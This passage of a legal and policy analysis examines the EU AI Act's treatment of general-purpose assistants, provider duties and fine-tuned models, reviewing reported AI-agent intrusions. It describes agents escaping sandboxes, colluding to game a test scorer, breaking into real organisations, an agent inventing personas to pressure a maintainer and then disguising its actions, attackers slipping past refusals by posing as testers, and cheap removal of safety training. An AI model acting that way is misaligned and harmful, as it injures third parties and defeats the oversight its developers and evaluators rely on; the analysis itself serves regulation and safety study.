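The Commission can reasonably reply that, on its reading, Article 25(1)(c) would still apply to general-purpose systems whose providers have properly excluded high-risk uses. It restates the clause two paragraphs after its test, so it evidently sees no conflict. The opposing reading also has an unattractive result. A company could sell its assistant to HR departments, say nothing about hiring, and leave each department to become the provider of software that it did not write and cannot inspect.

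The Act's wording seems to support the opposing reading when a provider is merely silent. If the provider's sales material gives hiring as an example, however, the wording supports the Commission, because the definition of intended purpose covers sales material and hiring is a high-risk use. The Commission also calls the high-risk category's scope "limited and proportionate", which is hard to reconcile with a rule that covers every capable assistant with carelessly written terms. A final version that kept the part about promotion but dropped the part about silence would be easier to defend in court, but it would cover far fewer products.

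### When a customer changes the purpose

The terms also determine who is responsible when an employer uses the assistant to filter applicants. If the assistant was high-risk from the start, the software company is its provider and the employer is an ordinary deployer. If the company had properly excluded hiring, the employer has changed the assistant's intended purpose and becomes the provider, so it must carry out the conformity assessment and meet the other provider duties.

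Schnurr, writing for the think tank CERRE, gives a similar example. A company licenses a chat system through an API and sends it a job description, CVs and prepared instructions. The system returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company has become the provider of a recruiting tool without changing the system itself, because provider status depends only on the system's purpose.

Most offices will use an assistant less deliberately than this. Schnurr describes HR staff who rank candidates by hand but ask a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare skills and degrees. In his university example, teachers use one to write exam questions and sample solutions but grade the students' answers themselves. He thinks it is unclear whether either employer has changed the system's purpose. A low threshold for such a change would turn many ordinary customers into providers, which he considers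 contrary to the Act's risk-based approach. The uncertainty he describes is real, though the CERRE members that supported or contributed to his paper's series include Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in the answer.

Agents make this problem worse. Suppose a manager tells an assistant to fill a vacancy by Friday, and it finds the applications in a shared mailbox and ranks them without further instructions, even though nobody has decided to use it as a recruiting tool. Schnurr concludes that Article 25(1)(c) is "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and he asks for further guidance. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

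Under Article 25(2), once a customer takes over as provider of a system, the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system. It must still give the new provider the help listed in the Digital Omnibus, unless it has "clearly specified" that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

This exception overlaps with paragraph 12 of the draft, so for general-purpose systems the Commission's reading leaves little of the cooperation duty that the legislators spelled out in July. To stay out of the high-risk category, a company with a general-purpose assistant must exclude high-risk uses clearly and consistently. Doing so will normally satisfy the exception too, so the company owes no help to a customer who uses the assistant for hiring anyway. If the company says nothing, it is the provider of a high-risk system, and there is no new provider to help. The duty could still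 apply to a company that excludes hiring from the standard product but invites customers to build hiring tools on it, though such an invitation might count as promoting a high-risk use.

Article 25(4), as amended, may give the employer another way to get information. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. The requirement covers suppliers of AI models, systems and tools, and has no exception for suppliers that have forbidden high-risk uses. But a supplier that has forbidden the employer's use is very unlikely to sign an agreement to support it, and would probably cut off the employer's access instead.

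### General products and dangerous models

The draft does not make the inheritance argument unnecessary, because the two cover different sets of products. If general-purpose systems are high-risk by default, the draft already brings closer oversight to the best-known products built on frontier models, but these are not the same set that the inheritance argument would cover.

| Product | Under the draft guidelines | Under an inheritance rule |
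|---|---|---|
| General assistant on a systemic-risk model | High-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses | Closer oversight |
| General assistant on an ordinary model | High-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses | No extra oversight |
| Laptop-update agent on a systemic-risk model | Not high-risk | Closer oversight |
| Laptop-update agent on an ordinary model | Not high-risk | No extra oversight |

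The draft treats the two general assistants alike because both could rank applicants. This makes sense if the concern is unfair hiring, since a weak model may well rank people worse than a strong one, but less sense if the concern is the added danger of frontier capabilities, which the draft does not address.

Narrow products can also do a lot of damage. *AI Agents Under EU Law* sorts common agents into nine types and lists the laws that apply to each. Most share the same basic architecture, a language model that calls tools. A recruitment agent is high-risk, but an accounting agent that approves invoices and triggers payments through a banking connection is high-risk only if it also judges creditworthiness. The accounting agent's provider describes one clear purpose, so paragraph 12 of the draft does not apply, however capable the underlying model is.

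The office assistant shows another weakness of the draft as a substitute. Its maker can take it out of the high-risk category by rewriting its documents, and most makers presumably will, because that is much cheaper than a conformity assessment. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) warns of "risk hacking", in which companies that measure their own risk do so in a way that gets them a lower classification. A company that excludes hiring and actually prevents it is not cheating, and job applicants are safer for it. But the exclusion does nothing about cyberattacks, which are not an Annex III use and which no customer requested.

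The ban on sexual images comes closer to what supporters of the inheritance argument want. It applies to what a system's capabilities make foreseeable, and a provider complies by installing safeguards that work, such as refusal training, output filters and ways to detect abuse; a disclaimer would not be enough. Under a similar rule for cyberattacks, the software company would have to find out whether its assistant can foreseeably and repeatedly break into servers and, if so, prevent it. This rule would apply to narrow and general products alike, but only to those that leave the dangerous ability accessible, which matches the weaker of Carey's two claims about inherited risk. It would be harder to enforce than the ban on images, because an inspector can recognise a forbidden image by sight, while a break-in may consist of twenty ordinary commands.

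### What high-risk duties would do about systemic harm

If the company's terms don't address high-risk uses and the assistant does become high-risk, Gasiola and colleagues explain that the duties scale with the system's intended purpose and concrete risks, and that the provider must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. They describe risk under the Act as harm mainly to health, safety and fundamental rights. In hiring, the main concern is discrimination. The company would therefore check whether its assistant ranks women below equally qualified men, but would have much less reason to check whether it attacks other companies' servers while looking for a missing invoice.

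Still, the duties would help somewhat against larger harms. The Act's definition of systemic risk also mentions health, safety and fundamental rights, so the two categories overlap. A provider of a high-risk system must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. Automatic logs would help investigators reconstruct the break-in, and a person with the power to stop the assistant might prevent it.

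Other parts of the high-risk rules help less than their names suggest. The cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 mainly protects the assistant from attackers, so it does little for a supplier that the assistant attacks. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Act itself covers malicious misuse relatively little, while the Code of Practice requires the model's provider to take extensive measures against it. Each provider of a high-risk system also assesses only its own product. If a thousand companies build assistants on the same flawed model, each may record a modest risk, and none has to consider what happens if all the assistants fail at the same time.

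High-risk status would therefore bring a good deal of closer oversight, much of it directed at the wrong danger.

### Adding systems to Annex III

Under Article 7, the Commission can add or modify uses on the high-risk list without a new law. It does this by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission describes this power as a way to keep the list future-proof, and it must review the list every year.

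A new entry in Annex III must meet two conditions under Article 7(1). The systems must be intended for use in one of the eight areas the annex already covers, such as education or employment, and their risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as that of the systems already listed. Gasiola and colleagues note that the Commission has not presented a specific method for calculating risk, so the comparison would be largely a matter of judgement. The comparison could favour adding some agents, because Article 7(2) requires the Commission to consider how autonomously a system acts and how many people it could harm.

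But an entry for "systems built on a systemic-risk model" would fail the condition about areas, because it identifies systems by a component rather than by their use. It would cover a recruitment tool, a travel guide and a spelling checker if they all used the same frontier model.

The Commission could add a narrower entry under critical infrastructure. This is already one of the eight areas, but its current entry covers only safety components. The new entry could cover agents that install software on the computers of power grids or water networks, whichever model they contain. The electricity company that uses the coding agent on its grid would then know its status. The same agent on ordinary laptops would remain outside the list, as would the office assistant, because neither belongs to any of the eight areas. Adding a new area would require the Parliament and the Council to amend the Act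 again.

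## Intrusions by AI agents: what the model and the surrounding system each contributed

The example of the office assistant breaking into a supplier's server is invented, but AI agents have broken into real organisations since 2025. These intrusions offer some evidence on the inheritance argument, which is that a model's systemic risk passes into the system that contains it. They also show how much depends on the system, especially on what the agent could reach and which safeguards were switched on.

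### A spying campaign built on Claude Code

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. A few of the attacks succeeded, and the group took login details and sensitive data from some victims.

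The group had built a framework around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical tasks, gave them to separate instances of Claude, and tracked the results over several days. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The framework wasn't especially advanced. The group relied mostly on freely available security tools and focused its own development work on connecting them to the model.

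The scaffolding contributed a lot, since it turned a coding assistant into a system that could attack many targets at once. The model, Claude, contributed the skill but also made many mistakes. It often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

Unlike most of the later incidents, this one happened on a public product, and the attackers had to get past the safeguards of a model trained to refuse such work. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Each task also looked legitimate on its own, so the campaign is a real case of the weakness Faroldi describes in message-by-message filters.

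Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity. The company banned the accounts over the next ten days, warned victims and improved its classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests. Earlier detection by the model's provider would have been the most promising way to stop the campaign. Closer oversight of downstream products would have done very little, because a spy agency will not register its attack framework or put it through a conformity assessment.

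### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet when it should not have. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six runs had led to intrusions at three real organisations, the earliest in April. The tests took place in or around an environment provided by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular meant that it was connected to the internet.

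Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm. In four runs it attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, obtaining login details and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package, including one at a security company, and Mythos 5 used the credentials it collected there to get further into that company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

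Anthropic considers the three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. Properly checking the internet connection before the tests would have prevented all three, and live monitoring could have ended them sooner. Anthropic had also switched off the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public products, to measure what the models could do without them. It says the public safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. That may well be right, but Anthropic is judging its own safeguards, and the espionage campaign had already got past an earlier version of them.

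The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four runs and carried on. Mythos 5 noted early that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The internal model, the newest of the three, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic takes some encouragement from this, but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

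It is less clear that these intrusions count as systemic risk under the AI Act. Anthropic says that Claude used basic methods against poorly protected systems and did not exploit any complex flaws. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh read the definition as requiring the danger to be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones. An older model with the same open connection might have got into some of the same systems. It would perhaps have stopped trying sooner than Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to publish its package, but nobody tested an older model under the same conditions.

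### The attack on Hugging Face

The intrusion by OpenAI's agents is better evidence of a danger specific to frontier models. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well they can exploit software flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service that was connected to the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in this service, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

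According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-level control of a cluster of its servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt carried out the investigation with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

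Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The training also unintentionally rewarded some bad behavior. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and received full credit. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on.

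GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI does sell, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, by Greenblatt's estimate. OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale. Without knowing how many of the agents ran on each model, their shares of the activity are weak evidence of how prone each was to it. They are therefore also weak evidence that the way a model is trained matters more here than its size. If training does matter more, the AI Act's compute threshold is only a rough guide to this danger.

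OpenAI's test setup also contributed a lot. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some agents could use far more computing effort per problem than OpenAI's public products allow, and agents with more of it were more likely to join the message board. The classifiers were off, as they were at Anthropic.

The agents' motives were rather mundane. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI describes agents looking for answers to the test. Greenblatt found that the most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)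 reports that many agents already had the answer they needed, and that the scorer never ran the extra check they were worried about.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI also missed several chances to stop the break-in. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After the agents crashed the package service on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. It connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. Stopping the tests in June would probably have prevented the break-in.

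This incident supports the inheritance argument more than any other. OpenAI had limited the agents' access, and they got past the limit by finding flaws that nobody knew about. A weaker model in the same sandbox might have stayed inside it. If so, a frontier model makes a system's existing barriers less reliable, as well as adding skill at the assigned task. The company behind the office assistant could give it one narrow connection and believe this is safe because it was safe with last year's model.

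The comparison with the office assistant is imperfect because none of the agents in these tests was part of a product on sale, and products normally come with at least some of the safeguards that OpenAI had removed.

### What the safeguards changed

After the attack, OpenAI created a test to find out how much those safeguards matter. The test measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this rate can fall to less than 1% of the baseline when the model runs with the production software and standing instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Codex also has an optional review mode, in which a second model checks risky actions before the agent carries them out. OpenAI found that the second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI examined.

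A hundredfold difference would be remarkable, and this experiment comes closest to the comparison the question needs, one that changes the surrounding system and keeps the model the same. But OpenAI gives few details, and does not say which model it used or how many runs it did. It also changed the software and the instructions together, so nobody can tell which of them helped. OpenAI credits the Codex software in one passage of its report and the ChatGPT software in another. The outside investigators did not check the result. Greenblatt explains that the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope agreed with OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company limited the review to events between 7 and 13 July.

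If the result holds up, it counts against Carey's stronger claim, that every system inherits the risk of its model, because a product in which the dangerous behaviour is a hundred times rarer has not inherited all of that risk. His weaker claim, that a system may inherit the risk, is easier to defend, since the result means a builder's choices can make a very large difference.

A downstream provider may not get all the safeguards around a model. Filters that the model's provider runs on its own machines can protect every customer of its API, but Codex's software and instructions apply only to Codex. The twenty-person company writes its own instructions and its own loop for turning replies into actions, and OpenAI's experiment does not show how much, if at all, these would reduce the rate. A company that hosts a downloadable model itself may also lack the provider's filters.

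### The same test with different models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran something close to the opposite experiment, in which the setup stays roughly the same and the model changes. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks in July 2026. The institute deliberately left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and ran the models with the developers' classifiers switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

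| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people online and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on an alert human.

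On these figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%, so the model seems to matter even when the access is the same. However, the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. If Mythos 5 received more of those prompts, they would explain part of the difference. They do not explain all of the behaviour, because some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

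AISI did every run with the internet on and the classifiers off, so the figures cannot show how much either condition contributed. To find out, AISI would have to repeat the runs, changing one condition at a time. An agent with no route to the internet probably would not have written to the maintainer, unless it found a way out as OpenAI's agents did. None of AISI's agents tried to escape their sandbox, perhaps because they had no need to.

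AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. This supports the inheritance argument, because the same permission became more dangerous when a more capable model had it. AISI is now adding tighter network controls and live monitoring to these tests.

### How software changes what a model can do

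The surrounding software also affects how capable a model is. The clearest figures come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with an adapter designed for OpenAI's models, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026).

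The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points higher than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. The adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% run compared with $26,000 for the standard one.

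OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports an effect similar to Astra's. GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the software kept the model's reasoning and compressed older material to make room for new.

The 37-point difference is in game performance and does not measure a difference in risk, because a better memory for games does not make an agent more inclined to attack anyone. But an intrusion also requires planning over many steps, so a provider that tests its model's cyber abilities with poor scaffolding could seriously underestimate them. The Code of Practice already tells providers to test with tools or scaffolding for this reason.

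Hacker and Holweg could fairly point out that the better software came from the model's own provider, OpenAI, which probably knows more than most of its customers about getting the best out of its models. OpenAI's own tests may therefore come close to measuring the most that any downstream product could do, and repeating them for each product would add little. This argument is good for capability but weaker for behaviour, because the OpenAI and AISI results suggest that behaviour depends a great deal on instructions, permissions and monitoring, and the product's builder decides many of these.

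### What is known about ordinary products

All of these intrusions except the espionage campaign began in tests run by a laboratory or a government institute, usually with safeguards deliberately removed. AISI says there is "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios". In advice to organisations that use agents, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote after the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures that two reports in nine days do not establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, but these also concern the companies that develop the models.

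The closest examples from ordinary products are the two coding agents mentioned earlier, Amazon's Kiro and Google's Antigravity. Kiro caused damage by deleting a running service. The Antigravity case was only a demonstration by security researchers that a website could turn the agent against its user. Neither agent broke into anyone else's systems, and both belong to very large companies that also develop models. In none of the cases here did a product from an independent firm, like the maker of the office assistant, attack a stranger's server during a normal job.

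The simplest explanation is that such attacks are rare, because the safeguards work and an accountant's assistant seldom gets an impossible task with an enormous budget. It is also possible that nobody has looked for them. Anthropic found its three incidents only by searching its records, months after the first one, and the two victims it reached had noticed nothing. The AI Act does not require the maker of the accountant's assistant to search its records or report what it finds. The model's provider does see the traffic through its API, which is how Anthropic caught the spies, so it would probably detect a large campaign but might miss a single break-in over a missing invoice.

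Ordinary security measures, which need no new legal category, would have prevented several of these incidents. Anthropic needed to check that a connection was closed, and AISI needed to limit where its agents could go. The office assistant could likewise be limited to the accountants' own mail and files, which would be sensible with any model, even one far below the systemic-risk threshold. But the attack on Hugging Face is the reason not to rely completely on such measures.

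A direct test of the inheritance argument would run one ordinary product, such as the office assistant, with a frontier model and then with an older one, under the same permissions and instructions. The difference in harmful behaviour would be the risk that came with the frontier model. Repeating the test with narrower permissions would show how much of that risk the builder can remove. None of the comparisons above does this. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the findings. Similar logs from the companies that build on the models would show how often the problem occurs outside the laboratory.

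## Companies that fine-tune or host a systemic-risk model themselves

Anthropic could stop the spies who used Claude Code because the model ran on Anthropic's machines, where its staff could see the requests and close the accounts. They could have done neither if the spies had downloaded the model. Some developers allow such downloads by publishing a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can then run the model on their own servers or fine-tune it, which means training it further.

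SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported in September 2026 on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, an open-weight model that Xiaomi ranks just ahead of two others, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. A high ranking doesn't make any of them a systemic-risk model in the legal sense, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* doesn't list any open-weight models that are. The Commission does make clear that open-source developers are exempt from some documentation duties only if their model doesn't have systemic risk.

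### Three ways to run the same model

Three hypothetical companies sell accountants the same office assistant, built on one systemic-risk model. The first calls the model through the developer's API. The second downloaded the weights and runs them unchanged. The third fine-tuned its copy on ten years of accountants' letters.

| | Calls the API | Runs downloaded weights | Fine-tunes downloaded weights |
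|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training inside the model | Intact | Intact | Possibly weaker |
| Filters on requests and replies | Developer, and the company if it adds its own | Company | Company |
| Monitoring | Developer and company | Company | Company |
| Updates to the model | Developer | Company | Company, which may have to repeat its fine-tuning |
| Shut-off | Developer or company | Company | Company |
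| Article 55 duties | Developer | Developer, with one exception | Developer for the original; company for its version only after a significant change |
| Duties for the assistant as a product | Company | Company | Company |

A company that downloads a systemic-risk model gets its safety training, which is part of the weights, but not the developer's filters and monitoring. The company can install its own filters, though the AI Act does not require filters against cyberattacks in an assistant that isn't high-risk.

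A developer can quickly replace a faulty model behind its API, but the replacement may change products that worked well. In Schnurr's example, a vendor swaps the model inside a high-risk recruitment tool. This significantly changes the tool's accuracy, so the tool may need a new assessment. A company with its own copy of a model avoids these unexpected changes, but it keeps the old model's flaws until it installs a newer one.

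In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats a model as the same model throughout its development, availability and use. The developer must therefore keep assessing and reducing systemic risk for as long as people use the model. It has very few ways to do this for downloaded copies. It can publish a warning or a safer version, but it can't see who still runs the old one. The Commission can request that a provider recall a model from the market, which could be quick if the model is offered through an API. Recalling an open-weight model would stop new downloads from the developer's site, but existing copies would keep working on other people's servers.

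The exception in the table concerns developers that keep their models out of the EU. If a developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU from a model's distribution and use, but another company builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission considers the second company the model's provider. That company could then have to meet all the obligations in Article 55, even if it hasn't changed the model's weights.

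### The one-third test

The AI Act recognises that companies can fine-tune a model into a new one, but does not specify when they become its provider. The European Commission thinks they should become the provider only after a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". It treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indication of such a change.

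For a model trained with 6×10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 2×10^25 FLOP. Suppose the third company fine-tuned it with 10^23 FLOP, about as much as developers typically need to train a one-billion-parameter model from scratch. That would be 0.5% of the threshold.

The line in this example is also twice the systemic-risk threshold. A company could use 1.9×10^25 FLOP to modify the model and stay below the line, but if it used the same amount to train a new model, the Act would presume that model had high-impact capabilities.

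The third company may not know how much compute the developer used, or be able to estimate it. In that case, the Commission's fallback cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a systemic-risk model, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, and the company's fine-tuning would use only about 3% of that amount. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the cutoff is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22 FLOP. The same fine-tuning would use three times that amount, so the company would become a provider. It would owe only the lighter duties that apply to every general-purpose model, but it is odd that a modification can count as significant on an ordinary model and as negligible on a much more dangerous one.

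The Commission uses a proportion because training on a given amount of data takes more compute when the model is larger. A fixed threshold would therefore treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. The Commission also argues that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the systemic risk, so the modifier should take over the duties. This implies that the original developer can foresee the effects of smaller modifications.

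If a company modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the threshold, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the company must notify the Commission within two weeks and comply with Article 55. For technical documentation, copyright and the summary of training data, the company need only cover its own modification. The law firm CMS's guide, *General-purpose AI models*, describes the modifier's duties in general as limited in this way, but the Commission does not explain how a systemic-risk assessment could be limited to the modification. For example, if further training makes a model better at finding flaws in software, the danger comes from the new skill together with everything the model could already do.

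Companies can also fine-tune some models through an API, while the developer keeps the weights. The Commission would decide case by case which of them modified the model, and considers control over the weights a potentially important factor. If it decides that the developer did, the one-third test does not apply. A model trained further by or on behalf of its original provider counts as the same model, so the existing duties continue.

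The test can leave a gap for models just below the systemic-risk threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that fine-tuning likely counts towards that threshold. If a company adds 10^24 FLOP to a model that took 9.5×10^24, the total passes 10^25. But the company has added only about a tenth of the original compute, so it would normally not become the provider, and the developer's original model was below the threshold. On a literal reading, nobody would have the Article 55 duties for the fine-tuned model unless the Commission intervened.

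The one-third test appears to be unchanged. In May 2026, the publication page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) listed only the version of 18 July 2025, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* presented the test as current in April 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one passage and July 2026 in another, apparently by mistake, but reports no change to the test. The Commission expects that few modifications meet the threshold today, and says it may change its approach as companies use more compute for them.

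### What a small fine-tune can change

The one-third test measures how much training a company adds, but a company can weaken a model's safeguards with very little training. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews several studies in which researchers undid a model's safety training at relatively low cost while largely preserving its abilities. In another study, fine-tuning on common, harmless data accidentally weakened the safeguards, both in open models and in models available through an API. Training the third company's assistant to write like an accountant could therefore also make it more likely to help with an attack.

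These studies date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have been working on safeguards that are harder to remove, so the results may not carry over exactly to current models. But the studies show that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident, so even a company with good intentions would have to test its version to know whether the safeguards still work.

Fine-tuning can also add abilities. Williams and colleagues describe work by Tom Davidson and others on ways to improve a finished model, including fine-tuning, better prompts and tools. Most of the methods improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. For the model in the example, 1% would be 6×10^23 FLOP, about 33 times below the line, while a fivefold increase would bring its training compute to 3×10^26 FLOP.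 The gains were on particular benchmarks, so they don't mean that the model became five times better at everything. Still, they suggest that the amount of compute used in a modification is a poor guide to how much it changes what a model can do.

The European Commission could answer that the one-third test is only indicative. A small fine-tune that removes a model's refusals might still change systemic risk significantly, and whoever made it would then be a provider. But in its *General FAQ*, the Commission writes that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", which it equates with crossing the one-third threshold. A company that has stayed far below that threshold would have good reason to think it is not a provider.

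Such a company could also argue, unconvincingly, that removing a model's safeguards doesn't change its systemic risk. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh suggest that a very capable model with near-perfect guardrails might not exhibit systemic risk. The European Commission rejects that argument when a developer uses it to avoid classification, because it considers that the model still poses systemic risks that the developer must keep mitigating. The company could infer that the risk is the same with or without safeguards, but requiring mitigation would then be pointless. The guidelines would still be clearer if they mentioned the removal of safeguards as a significant change.

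Hacker and Holweg propose a hybrid legal test in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), the test treats system prompts, document retrieval and fine-tuning with minor adjustments as insubstantial changes. Fine-tuning with substantial adjustments, training on human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) count as substantial. The test would therefore cover someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals, however little compute that takes. The third company's fine-tuning on letters would probably count as a minor adjustment, so an accidental loss of safeguards could still go unnoticed.

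### When the developer no longer has control

The inheritance argument is most convincing for downloaded weights, because its third premise, that model-level safeguards leave some of the risk in place, needs little further proof once some of those safeguards are gone. The second company doesn't get the kind of product software and instructions that made attacks much rarer in OpenAI's experiments, so it has to build its own. The third company may be selling a model that behaves differently from the one the developer assessed.

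Not every product built on downloaded weights is dangerous. The accountants who use the assistant can't reach its weights, and what it can do to a supplier's server still depends on its permissions. Closer oversight of the assistant would help with failures of the product itself, such as an accidental break-in while it searches for an invoice. It would not stop someone who wanted the model for an attack, because that person could download the same weights without buying the assistant.

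The decision that matters for deliberate misuse is whether to release the weights. The developer of a systemic-risk model must assess this risk before release, and it should assume that someone will remove the safeguards, since it cannot take the weights back. If the model would be too dangerous without safeguards, the developer can keep the weights private and offer access through an API.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a family of protein-design models that the developer has released in two ways. Anyone can download the smallest version of ESM3, while the two larger ones are available only through an API with safety filtering. ESM3's reported training compute, about 10^24 FLOP, is below the systemic-risk threshold, and Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3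 at present. They also point out that all three versions have the same core functions, so it isn't clear how much danger the filtered API prevents.

A developer that releases its weights can restrict fine-tuning in the licence. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, suggests such restrictions for commercial models, along with a term requiring customers to compensate the developer if their breach gets it fined. Orrick warns that an open-source developer could lose its exemptions by adding terms. But those exemptions don't cover systemic-risk models, and the Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions even in open-source licences. Enforcement is harder, because a developer that can't see how customers use its model will seldom learn that one has broken the licence.

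Assessing the release in advance therefore works well against the worst kinds of misuse, but less well against failures in a particular product. A developer can foresee that some fine-tunes will weaken its safeguards, but it can't know that this has happened in the third company's assistant. Williams and colleagues likewise think developers are unlikely to predict or mitigate the risks of every possible modification.

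Another objection is that the modifier may be unable to run the evaluations. A twenty-person company would have to hire specialists in biological weapons, and it may know little about how the developer trained the model. Williams and colleagues note that modifiers often have only partial knowledge of this, although a company with the weights may be better able to find and fix problems than one that fine-tunes through an API.

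This is a good reason not to impose all of Article 55 on the third company, but the company could still have a smaller duty. It could give the model the same set of dangerous requests before and after fine-tuning and see whether it refuses fewer of them. It could then repeat the comparison inside the assistant, with the assistant's real tools and permissions. These comparisons would find the most obvious loss of safeguards, though not every new ability, and they would be easier if developers published suitable tests with their weights.

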